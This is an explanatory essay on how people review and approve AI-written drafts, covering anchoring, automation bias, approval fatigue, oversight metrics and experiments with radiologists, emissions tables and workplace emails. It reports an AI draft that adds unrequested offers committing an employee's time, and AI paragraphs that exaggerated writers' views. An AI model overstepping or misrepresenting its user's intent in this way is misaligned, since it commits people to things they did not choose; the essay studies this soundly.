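# AI-written drafts and the judgment of the people who approve and send them

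## What an approval is supposed to add

AI systems now write many of the emails, replies to patients, reports and pieces of code that go out under a person's name. Often the system writes a draft, and a person (the approver) reads it and then edits, rejects or sends it. This draft-and-approve workflow rests on the assumption that the approver adds their own judgment.

In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine that their boss wants them to lead a new client proposal, due at the end of next week. They already have two projects with critical deadlines in the next ten days, and the proposal would take about 15 more hours, so they have to decline. A "Generate Draft" button brings up an email written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It opens with thanks, and sets out the two projects and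 the 15 hours before the refusal: "I can't accept the proposal assignment at this time". It then has the employee make three offers that the scenario never mentions, and ask the boss to choose between them: outlining the proposal, mentoring a colleague to lead it, or starting a first draft for someone else to finish.

The employee reads this, presses send, and confirms when a box appears with the question "Are you sure you want to send this email to your boss?" No real boss received these emails, since the participants were role-playing. In a real office, the boss would now be expecting help from someone with no spare hours, and starting that first draft could take a good part of the 15 hours that the refusal was meant to save. The employee approved the offer, but it is much less clear whether the employee decided to make it.

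### Where people approve drafts

Email is the most familiar setting for AI-written drafts. Gmail's Suggested Replies puts a drafted answer at the bottom of an incoming message. According to Google, the user taps the draft, edits it if they want to, and taps Send. Gmail's "Help me write" can also take details such as hotel booking codes from the user's other messages, and Google says it can do this without explicit instructions. Microsoft's Copilot does similar work in Outlook. These tools are no longer only for paying customers. Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail* lists personal accounts in the United States among those that have "Help me write".

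It matters how much the user has decided before the draft appears. 9to5Google (2026) gives the example of an aunt who asks whether she should bring cake instead of pie to a family gathering. If the user types "tell her pie" and asks for a polite version, the AI helps with the wording. If the user taps a suggested reply instead, the AI may also have chosen between cake and pie, and the user learns of that choice by reading the draft.

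Hospitals use the same arrangement for patient messages: software drafts a reply, and a doctor or nurse reads it before it goes out. Coding agents, which are AI systems that change files and run commands on a computer, propose an edit or a command and wait for the programmer to allow it. The programmer is approving an action, which may take effect within a second and can be harder to put right than a clumsy sentence. For example, a deleted file may be impossible to recover.

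The newest setting is the personal agent, an AI system that works in the background through accounts the user has connected. OpenAI's version is called Dots. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that Dots can send emails and make purchases, and that OpenAI opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on December 2, 2026. Meta's rival agent, Muse, can compare gifts after the shopper has closed the app. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), it still needs separate approval for each purchase, even if the shopper has connected the store and saved a payment method. OpenAI's stated rule for Operator, an earlier agent, was that it needed approval before any significant action, and Futurism quotes sending an email as one of the company's two examples. Users of Dots, by contrast, can decide which actions still need approval.

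### What pressing send might show

A click on "send" carries very little information, and people read at least three different claims into it.

At the least, an approval is supposed to show that the approver read the text. Even this is uncertain, because someone who has looked only at the first line can click the same button. A confirmation box requires another click but doesn't show that the approver read the text again.

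People responsible for safety usually also want to know that the approver would have caught an error. For example, would the employee have stopped the draft if it had said 50 hours instead of 15, or had accepted the assignment? No single approval can establish this, because the approver did not see those faulty drafts. Somebody has to give approvers faulty drafts and count how many they approve.

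The remaining claim is that the approver would have said the same thing without the draft. The employee in the example would have declined either way, since the scenario required it, but might not have offered to mentor a colleague. Recipients such as the boss care about this claim, probably more than senders realise, because they take the email as evidence of what the sender thinks and is willing to do.

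An approval is an independent judgment when it rests on the approver's own assessment and would have been different if the draft had been wrong. This is the right standard when the approval is meant to stop mistakes. But it does not settle the question of authorship, because an approver can be very good at catching errors and still send words, or even positions, that they would not have chosen.

An employee who can veto a draft checks whether anything in it is bad enough to change. Many different refusals would pass that check, whether curt or apologetic, with or without an offer of help. Starting from a blank page, the employee would have written one of perhaps three or four of these. With a draft on the screen, the employee sends whichever one the model produced, as long as it is tolerable. Sakai and colleagues had a second draft of the same refusal, which Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet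 4.6 wrote from a Japanese prompt. It contains an apology, a question about whether someone else could take the proposal, and a promise to help with anything. A careful employee might approve either draft, and in that case the employee's care does not affect which promises reach the boss.

Yocco (2026), in *The Anchoring Effect in AI-Assisted Decisions*, makes a similar point about forms. A user has to work out a price when the field is empty, but if an AI system has already filled in $150, they only have to decide whether that is close enough. In Yocco's made-up example, someone who would have chosen $120 alone settles on about $135. Even if this user always caught absurd prices by refusing anything above $200, they would still approve a price about $15 higher than the one they would have set alone.

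The choice of options can have the same effect. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes an OpenAI demonstration in which a Dot detects that its user is working through dinner and suggests two delivery meals with prices. The user picks one, and the agent waits for approval before placing the order. The user can veto the order but doesn't control which restaurants appear on the screen.

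An employee can also be the author of a message without catching its errors. If the employee wrongly believes that a project is due on Friday, and the draft contains the same wrong date, they would have written the same sentence unaided, so they won't notice the mistake. An employee's agreement with a draft is weak evidence that they checked it when their belief and the draft could both come from the same mistaken source.

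How much it matters that the sender would not have chosen the same words depends on the text. Few people mind this with a sign-off like "Best regards", but it matters more when the draft offers several hours of the sender's work or gives a patient a doctor's reassurance.

### Three ways an approval can go wrong

Anchoring is the tendency of a first value or text to pull a later judgment toward it. An employee who would have estimated 15 hours but finds 30 in the draft may change it to 22 and feel that they have corrected it. Yocco's explanation, which follows the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich, is that moving away from a starting value takes effort, and people stop when they reach an answer that seems good enough.

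Automation bias means accepting a machine's output instead of looking for or weighing other evidence. Here the employee leaves the figure of 30 hours unchanged and never opens the project plan, because they assume the software had a source for the number.

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with many approval requests, most of them harmless. A programmer who has allowed sixty safe commands may allow the next one without reading it.

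Anchoring, automation bias and fatigue can all end in the same click, so a record of clicks won't show which one was involved. Anchoring could happen with a colleague's draft as easily as with a machine's, and it can affect even an approver who reads every word. Automation bias depends on the approver's belief about where the text came from, and it leads the approver to skip a check. Fatigue depends on the queue, and an approver might have looked properly at the same command if it had arrived alone and first thing in the morning. These causes can also combine, since a tired approver has more reason to trust the machine and less energy to move away from the first number it gave.

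Anchoring can improve a decision. In Yocco's price example, if $150 is correct, a user who moves from $120 to $140 because of the draft has made a better decision. Anchoring does harm when the approver is there to catch the system's mistakes, because it pulls the approver toward those mistakes. Yocco thinks anchoring "tends to win" when it conflicts with that task. That may be right, but the column is a designer's argument, and most of its examples are single numbers. An email contains facts, a tone and perhaps a promise, and a reader could be firm about the facts while being swayed by the draft on everything else.

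### How researchers measure it

Four quantities come up repeatedly in work on this question, and each is easy to over-read.

**Draft retention** is the share of the words in the sent text that come from the AI draft:

draft retention = draft words kept ÷ words sent

If a person cuts a 120-word draft to 80 words and adds 20 of their own, the sent email has 100 words and retention is 80 ÷ 100, or 0.8. Sakai and colleagues call this measure "AI reliance" and take a score of 1 to mean that the person submitted the draft unchanged. But someone who only deletes also scores 1. An employee who cuts the 30-word offer of help from a 110-word draft and sends the other 80 words untouched scores 80 ÷ 80, despite having made the most important decision in the email. Changing "can't" to "can" reverses the meaning of a sentence but hardly changes the score. If the person dictated the main points beforehand,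 high retention may mean only that the system followed instructions. Retention therefore measures where the words came from and is at best a rough guide to whose decision they express.

**Catch rate** is the share of faulty drafts or actions that the approver corrects or refuses. If 10 drafts contain a mistake and the approver corrects or refuses 6 of them, the catch rate is 60%. Calculating it requires knowing which drafts were faulty. In ordinary use nobody has the full list, so researchers often plant errors and see whether approvers notice them.

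**Approval rate** is the share of all drafts or actions that the approver lets through. Suppose the approver who refused 6 of the 10 faulty drafts also refused 2 of the 90 sound ones. With 8 refusals in 100, the approval rate is 92%. Someone who refused 8 drafts at random, without reading any, would have the same approval rate but an expected catch rate of only 8%. The approval rate is even less informative when faults are rare. With one bad draft in a thousand, a perfect approver passes 99.9% and a person who approves everything passes 100%. Companies can get the approval rate directly from their logs, which is presumably why it is reported so often. If a log counts edited drafts as approved, the rate can be very high even when the approver corrects many drafts heavily.

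**The anchoring index** compares two groups who answer the same question after they see different starting values:

anchoring index = (mean answer under the high anchor − mean answer under the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose two groups estimate how many hours a client proposal will take. One group sees a draft with an estimate of 10 hours and answers 14 on average, while the other sees an estimate of 30 and answers 24. The anchoring index is (24 − 14) ÷ (30 − 10), or 0.5. An index of 0 means the drafts' estimates made no difference to the average answer, and 1 means the average answers differed by as much as the drafts' estimates did. Calculating the index doesn't require the true number of hours, so it is useful for questions without a clear right answer, as long as people can answer on a numerical scale.

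The index is an average, however, so quite different behaviour can produce the same value. Suppose that everyone in the example would have said 18 hours without a draft. The index is 0.5 if every person moves halfway from 18 toward the number they saw, which means that every approver is somewhat anchored. It is also 0.5 if half of them copy the draft exactly and the other half ignore it, in which case half of the approvals are independent and half add nothing. Only the individual answers would show which of these happened.

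## Experiments on anchoring and on advice from machines

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100 before each question. They then asked participants whether a percentage, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, was higher or lower than that number. Participants moved up or down from the number to reach their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group whose number was 10, and 45% in the group whose number was 65. Using medians instead of means, the anchoring index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36. Participants had watched the spin, so they had no reason to take the number as a hint. Paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

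People can also supply their own anchor. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upward from there. An approver who reads two lines of a draft and forms an impression of the rest may be doing something similar.

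### Two explanations, and what they predict for editing

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment from the anchor, which is the idea behind Yocco's remark that people stop at an answer that seems good enough. Strack and Mussweiler (1997) say people stop at the nearest edge of the range of values they find acceptable. Someone who finds any answer between 25% and 45% plausible would stop at 25% if they started at 10%, and at 45% if they started at 65%.

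Strack and Mussweiler proposed selective accessibility instead. On this account, the question "is it higher or lower than 65%?" leads people to test whether the answer is about 65%. *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* describes this as selectively seeking information that fits the anchor. That information is then the easiest to use in the estimate. Strack, Bahnik and Mussweiler (2016), in *Anchoring*, add that the effect depends on whether the information that comes to mind applies to the judgment.

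The two accounts predict different things about how people edit a text. Suppose an employee has to decline a client proposal and gets a draft with three offers of help. If insufficient adjustment is right, the employee changes the draft until nothing in it bothers them, perhaps by cutting the three offers to one. They would not have added an offer to a draft that had none, and they would send a draft unchanged if they found it tolerable from the start. An employee with more time or a stronger motive should change the draft more, although this prediction fits poorly with the wheel experiment, where payment made no difference.

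If selective recall is right, most of the influence happens during reading. A draft that offers to mentor a colleague makes the employee think more about colleagues who would benefit from mentoring and less about the two deadlines in the next ten days. The employee could then rewrite every sentence and still make the offer. Draft retention would be near zero, even though the offer came from the draft. Researchers could test this by taking the draft away after one reading and asking the employee to write a new email. Selective recall predicts that the new email will include the offer. Insufficient adjustment predicts this only if people start from the draft as they remember it.

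Neither explanation of anchoring is secure. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in one direction from an anchor, and other experiments have contradicted selective accessibility. The effect is much better established than its causes, so a company that chooses a remedy because it suits one of these explanations is partly guessing.

### Estate agents and listing prices

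In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents and students tour a house and appraise it after seeing a listing price that the researchers had manipulated. Agents who saw the highest price, $149,900, valued the house at $128,754 on average, according to the property site EdgeProp. The agents had an average of seven to nine years of experience, but Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, reports that they anchored just as heavily as the students. The students admitted that the listing price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it, saying they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment.

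An agent could easily believe that the listing price had no influence. Someone who wrote down $128,754 had valued the house more than $21,000, or 14%, below its listing price, which must have felt like an independent judgment. The influence shows up only in a comparison with agents who saw a different listing price, and no agent had that comparison. An approver who has cut a paragraph from a draft is in the same position, so asking approvers whether the draft influenced them is a poor way to find out.

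A later study, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an anchoring index of 67% among estate agents, meaning that a listing price $1,000 higher raised their average valuation by about $670. Some of this effect may be reasonable. Sellers usually set a listing price on an agent's advice, so it normally carries information, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune. The agents may still have given it too much weight, but the index alone can't show how much weight was justified.

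### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In one of the standard experiments on advice from machines, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, which helps doctors decide on the next steps in care. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust it. Of the remaining 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

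| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the system's suggestion was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. The most experienced group still got only 45.5% of the wrongly labelled cases right, a rough figure because the group had only five readers. They had over 15 years of experience on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Every group also rejected the right category in nearly a fifth of the cases where the system offered it, so the readers were not simply copying.

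The gap of 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers may reflect the benefit of good advice as well as the harm of bad advice. The researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with radiologists working without AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine. If the inexperienced readers would have got 50% right alone, good suggestions added about 30 points and bad ones removed about 30. If they would have got 75% right alone, nearly all of the gap is harm from bad suggestions.

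AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 in which the tool had missed a cancer. In those 14 cases, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

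False alarms had no such effect. In the 14 cases where the tool marked something harmless, the readers' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. Perhaps a mark gives readers something definite to examine and dismiss, though they may also have been more cautious about recalling patients in the second round. Eye tracking showed that readers looked slightly less at cancers the tool had missed, with 0.44 fixations a second compared with 0.47 when they worked alone. This was a pilot study with only ten readers and an unusually high share of faulty advice. But if the asymmetry is real, employees reviewing AI-written drafts may be more likely to catch an invented offer of help, which they can see on the screen, than a deadline the draft left out.

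### Checking values that an AI had extracted

In a much larger experiment that comes closer to office work, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table had a value above it for a particular year and type of emission, "according to the AI", and participants had to mark the value correct or incorrect. The researchers had in fact prepared the values by hand, so they controlled which ones were wrong and how.

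Everyone saw the same ten tables. The researchers varied three things at random:

- whether a participant who flagged an error also had to type in the correct value;
- whether the AI's values in the first three tables were all right or all wrong;
- whether the most accurate 10% of participants would receive a bonus of £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95.

They then measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which contained an error.

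The small extra effort of typing the correct value made people flag fewer values as wrong, so they accepted more wrong values but also rejected fewer right ones. Overall accuracy was 68% among people who had to type corrections and 66% among those who did not, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics. Even without a loss of overall accuracy, the requirement would be harmful where missing an error is much worse than making a needless correction.

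Neither the bonus nor the first three tables had a clear effect. The second result is more surprising, because three wrong values in a row ought to make someone suspicious. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may have judged each table on its own, or already held beliefs about AI that a few examples could not change.

Participants who liked AI and automation accepted more wrong values and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct values. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. However, they measured attitudes for only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants, in a survey a week earlier. The study did not assign attitudes at random, so making a trusting employee more sceptical would not necessarily make them better at checking.

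The kind of error made the largest difference. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or the wrong type of emission. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the definitions from the instructions. Only 21% of participants correctly judged a value that looked wrong but was right under a technical distinction.

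Ignorance of the accounting rules, rather than automation bias, probably explains a good deal of the 31%. Someone who doesn't understand a rule will miss a violation of it whether or not a machine or a colleague has suggested the number, and the experiment had no comparison group that read the tables without a suggested value. Ignorance is hardly better for a company that relies on approvers, but correcting it takes training in the rules rather than a warning about overtrusting AI.

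### Evidence that people can move

Not every experiment finds anchoring. At computer science conferences, reviewers score a paper, read the authors' response and may then revise the score. Authors often complain that scores barely change. In *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024) tested whether anchoring was the reason.

One anchoring experiment recruited 108 researchers, most of them PhD students, to review a fake paper whose main result appeared in an animated chart. Half of the reviewers saw the chart working, with a final improvement of 0.4 points on a five-point scale. The other half saw it frozen on a frame that showed an improvement of 0.02. After the second group submitted their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical error, had them reload the page, and invited them to revise their scores.

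The reviewers with the frozen chart first gave the paper an average of 5.52 out of 10. They raised this to 5.91 after seeing the real result, while the reviewers who had seen it from the start gave 6.04. If the first group had anchored on their earlier scores, their revised scores should have stayed below the other group's, but the difference of 0.13 was not statistically significant. On the score for the paper's evidence, which the chart affected most directly, the first group's revised average was slightly higher than the other group's, at 2.39 against 2.35 out of 4. Liu and colleagues therefore found no significant evidence of anchoring.

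Only 15 of the 54 reviewers who had the chance to revise changed their overall score, yet the group's average ended up close to where it should have been. A low rate of changes is therefore weak evidence of anchoring, even if it would look like stubbornness in a conference's records. A log in which most drafts go out unedited is weak evidence for the same reason.

The overall scores are weak evidence that the gap between the groups closed, because scores varied so much from one reviewer to the next. Liu and colleagues estimated the chance that a random reviewer from the comparison group would give a higher score than a random reviewer from the frozen-chart group, where 50% means no difference. The estimate was 59% before the revision and 50% after it, but the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 40% to 61%. That range includes the original 59%, so the gap in overall scores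 may have stayed as wide as it had been. The scores for evidence give firmer support, because their interval after revision excludes the original gap.

These reviewers also had an advantage that an approver lacks, because somebody told them that the first version was broken and showed them the right one. The trial suggests that experts can abandon a first impression when given a clear reason, but an employee reading a faulty draft has to find that reason alone. The first impression was also the reviewers' own, so the trial provides little evidence about deference to machines.

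Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested advice from an AI in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. Ninety-seven doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult written cases, and 53 of them, chosen at random, saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 57.5% of evaluations with the AI and 37.2% without it. Of 69 responses that were right at first, only one became wrong after the doctor saw an incorrect suggestion.

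The true rate at which bad advice spoiled correct answers could be well above one in 69, because the 69 seem to be all of the AI group's correct first answers, including those where GPT-5 was also right and could not have misled anyone. In that group, 25.4% of first answers were right, which would come to about 69 if the group did roughly half of the 556 evaluations. The number of correct answers followed by bad advice must have been smaller, perhaps much smaller. The doctors also committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and other trials deliberately vary that order.

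The more common failure was not correcting a wrong answer when GPT-5 was right. Of the 178 responses in which the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, the doctor corrected only 85. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%, nearly 20 points above the doctors who had its help, so these doctors would have done better to accept more of its advice. This result is hard to explain if people simply accept what the machine tells them.

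### Why following advice often helps

A little algebra shows how far it pays to move toward advice. Suppose that a person's final answer is a weighted average of their own estimate and the advice:

final answer = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × advice

The weight w is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who copies it. If neither source is systematically too high or too low, and their errors are independent, then:

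expected squared error = (1 − w)² × (own typical error)² + w² × (typical error of the advice)²

An employee's estimates of how long a project will take might typically be off by 10 hours and the AI's by 5, with independent errors. If the employee moves halfway to the AI's number (w = 0.5), the typical error is √(0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 25), or about 5.6 hours. The best weight is 0.8, which reduces the error to about 4.5 hours, less than that of either source alone. So an employee who moves halfway looks heavily anchored but would do better to move further. At w = 0.5, the advice makes the employee's estimates worse on average only if the AI's typical error exceeds about 17 hours.

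The argument here depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent, which fails when the employee and the draft share a mistaken source. Higher overall accuracy can also hide a drop in the share of the AI's mistakes that the person catches. Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases, and a person working alone would be right in 75% of cases, whether or not the AI is right. With the AI's help, the person gets 90% of the 95 right and 40% of the other five. Overall accuracy rises from 75% to 87.5%, but accuracy on the AI's mistakes, which an approver is there to stop, falls from 75% to 40%.

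In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed studies of doctors using AI and found that the strongest evidence was for benefit. In a Swedish screening trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Evidence that reliance on AI does harm came from single studies or weaker designs, including the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. That experiment can show that readers follow bad suggestions, but not how often this happens in a clinic, because the researchers chose to make 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong.

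### The overall pattern

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled 106 experiments measuring people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.23). The employee in the algebra shows how both can be true, since the typical error of 5.6 hours together is smaller than the employee's 10 alone but larger than the AI's 5.

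People working with an AI did better than either alone when people were the stronger of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). One experiment in the collection showed both patterns, using the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy on different tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy the AI every time. On classifying images of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

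Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the advice. This seems plausible for the bird example. It would also mean that approvers add least in the areas where AI systems have overtaken people, and there are more of those each year. These averages weight all errors equally, though, and an approver who makes the typical email slightly worse could still be worth having if they stop the one that would have lost a client.

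The pattern has held up with newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second figure rests on much less data. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

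### From numbers and categories to prose

Approving an email differs from all of these tasks in ways that could make people either better or worse at it. No scale exists for measuring how far a polite refusal has moved toward the draft, and there is usually no single right version. People in the experiments also had to answer every case, while an employee can send a finished draft without forming a view on most of what it contains. The experimenters also planted far more errors than most offices would tolerate. In *Bias in the Loop*, four of the last seven values were wrong. Real errors are presumably rarer, which gives an approver less reason to look for them.

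On the other hand, employees know more about their own work than the crowdworkers knew about emissions tables. An employee may notice at once if the draft gives their own 15 hours as 50. On facts about their own work, employees are probably like the people classifying birds, but someone judging whether a refusal in a second language sounds rude may be closer to the people judging hotel reviews. The results on error types should carry over too. An employee who has never read a company rule won't notice that a promise breaks it, however carefully they read the email.

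Prose also comes with reasons, which a suggested number or category often lacks, and these could make a wrong answer more convincing or expose it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, most of them with GPT-4's advice in one of several formats. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it in 25% to 31% of cases if it came as a short answer and in 30% if it came with step-by-step reasoning, so longer text did not by itself make them more likely to accept an error. When GPT-4 gave a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, they followed the top suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases. The comparison is loose, because GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, and not on the same ones.

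It is also unclear which of the tasks in the meta-analysis an approval resembles. The 2024 paper by Vaccaro and colleagues separates decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options, from creation, where they produce open-ended content such as text or images. Combining people with AI led to losses in decision tasks (g = −0.27) and a gain in creation tasks (g = 0.19), although the gain was based on only 34 comparisons and was not clearly different from zero. Approving a draft resembles creation when an employee builds their own email from its pieces, and a decision when they read it and choose only whether to send or discard it. Email programs allow both, and how much of the draft remains in the sent email gives some indication of which one people are doing.

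## Experiments on how much of the draft is sent

People who ask for an AI-written draft usually send most of it. In the email experiment by Sakai and colleagues, the source of the refused client proposal, average draft retention was above 0.85 in both groups of participants and for both kinds of draft. High retention alone is weak evidence about people's judgment, because someone with good judgment would also keep most of a good draft. But every participant had also written an email on their own, so the researchers could estimate how much the drafts had influenced them.

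### Three emails to a boss

The analysis covers 175 full-time employees, 86 in Japan and 89 in the United States, who wrote in their own languages. Each wrote three emails to an imagined boss they had worked under for several years. One refused the client proposal, one asked for short-notice leave to attend a friend's wedding, and one objected to a plan to change a project's data collection method halfway through. The order of the emails varied between participants.

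Everyone wrote their first email without AI. For the other two, they could press a button to get a finished draft, then edit, send or ignore it. They had to click through the confirmation box each time.

One of the two drafts was direct and the other indirect. The contrast comes from the anthropologist Edward Hall, who distinguished low-context communication, which spells out its meaning and is more common in the United States, from high-context communication, which leaves more for the reader to infer and is more common in Japan. Sakai and colleagues scored each email by counting hedges, apologies, polite request forms and similar markers per 100 words. In the emails written alone, Japanese participants scored higher than Americans, as Hall's theory predicts.

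| Writers | Draft | Average retention | Change from own unaided email (markers per 100 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Indirect | 0.904 | +0.23 |
| Japanese | Direct | 0.869 | −3.70 |
| American | Indirect | 0.937 | +4.90 |
| American | Direct | 0.945 | −0.53 |

Across both groups, the indirect drafts raised the score by 2.60 markers per 100 words and the direct drafts lowered it by 2.09. One American who wrote alone said of the data collection plan, "I think we need to stick to our basics and revert changes." Another American, who had the indirect draft, apologised for the inconvenience and asked, in the draft's exact words, "would it be possible to reconsider the timing and procedure of the change?"

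### What the unaided email adds

The two American rows of the table show why retention is a poor measure of influence. Americans kept almost the same share of both drafts, but the indirect draft changed their style about nine times as much as the direct one. The direct draft was close to how they already wrote, at least on average and on this one score.

Comparing people with themselves also removes a lot of noise. Some people apologise in every email, and that habit affects their unaided score as much as their later ones. The unaided email always came first, so practice or boredom could have changed the later emails. But either would have shifted scores on the second and third emails in the same direction regardless of the draft, and scores shifted in opposite directions with the two drafts. The researchers also varied which style came first and which scenario went with it, so very little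 except the drafts could explain a gap of 4.7 markers per 100 words.

Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture. A simpler possible explanation is that anyone who sends nine-tenths of a draft ends up close to its style, so people whose own style was further from the draft's move further. This would happen even if clashing drafts were no harder to resist. Japanese participants resisted them slightly more, keeping 87% instead of 90%.

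In the statistical model, the change score was 0.93 lower for each extra marker per 100 words in a participant's unaided email. If one employee used ten more markers per 100 words than a colleague when writing alone, their AI-assisted emails would therefore differ by only about 0.7 markers per 100 words. The drafts may have nearly erased individual style, but a similar number would appear with no AI involved if a single short email is a bad guide to how the same person writes about something else. A second unaided email from each participant would have settled this, but they wrote only one.

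Participants didn't necessarily mind being influenced by the drafts. When asked afterwards which draft had felt more natural or appropriate, 63% of the Americans and 42% of the Japanese chose the one that clashed with their culture or said both felt equally natural. An American who thinks the apologetic draft suits an email to a boss has made a judgment, though perhaps one they would never have made without seeing that draft.

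### What the email experiment leaves open

The analysis covers only the 175 people who chose to generate both drafts. Nearly all of the Japanese participants did (86 of 89), but only 89 of the 139 Americans. Some of the Americans who never generated a draft said they wanted to express what they really felt, or did not trust AI with delicate matters. Excluding the other 50 Americans makes Americans look more reliant on AI than they were. If those 50 had sent no AI text, average retention would have been about 0.60 across all 139 Americans, compared with 0.94 among the 89 in the analysis. The higher figure applies to people who ask for a draft, and may not apply to people whose email program shows them one unasked.

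The researchers also chose drafts that contrasted in style. They gave three AI models nine candidate scenarios, prompting each model once in English and once in Japanese for each scenario. For each type of email, they used the highest- and lowest-scoring drafts from the scenario with the widest gap in style. Across all 54 drafts, switching the prompt from English to Japanese raised the average score by only 2.7 markers per 100 words. The shifts would probably be smaller with ordinary drafts, though there is no obvious reason they would disappear.

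No email reached a real boss, so a participant who wanted to finish had little to lose by accepting the draft. Sakai and colleagues say they can't tell whether the high retention came from ease, trust in the AI's writing or the experimental set-up. The direct version of the leave request mistakenly asks for Wednesday to Friday off, although the employee in the scenario leaves on Thursday evening. The number of people who corrected the dates would be better evidence of their judgment than the retention score, but the experiment was about style and the paper doesn't report that number.

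*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes security analysts who use AI-written draft reports to help close tickets. Across 108 tickets, they reused an average of 85.5% of the draft, close to the figures in the email experiment, but the amount varied widely. They reused at least 95% of the draft in 55% of tickets and less than three-quarters in another 26%. When they used only part of a draft, they most often kept the analysis and deleted the recommended action.

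### The same writer on the same subject

The unaided emails dealt with different scenarios from the assisted ones, so they show a person's usual style but not what that person would have said in the same situation. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compares unaided and assisted writing on the same topics. In the study, 1,501 adults in the UK each considered three political proposals. For each proposal, they rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. An AI model then wrote a paragraph from one of these three inputs, and the participant edited it until it reflected their opinion.

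Participants edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and usually changed very little. In 63% of cases, they preferred the AI paragraph, with any edits they had made, to the one they had written themselves. In about half of those cases, they said the AI version reflected their opinion better. Convenience can't explain much of this preference, because they had already finished their own paragraph.

A separate group of 10,017 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing which were which. On scales of 0 to 100, the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in the AI versions and 7.8 points more confident. They also seemed 23.4 points more informative, which writers said they would welcome. They did not want to seem more extreme: the average acceptability of that change was 35 out of 100. So these writers had compared the two texts and chosen one, which is a real judgment, and the text they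 chose still misrepresented them in a way they disliked. Possibly they thought the clearer prose was worth it, or else they never noticed the exaggeration. (Whether their own opinions had moved as well is a separate question.)

The distortion was smaller when the writer had settled more beforehand. It averaged 10.5 points across the rating scales when the AI model was given only a number for the writer's agreement, and 4.8 points when the model was given the writer's full paragraph and told to rewrite it. This fits the difference between typing "tell her pie", where the sender has already decided the answer, and tapping a suggested reply.

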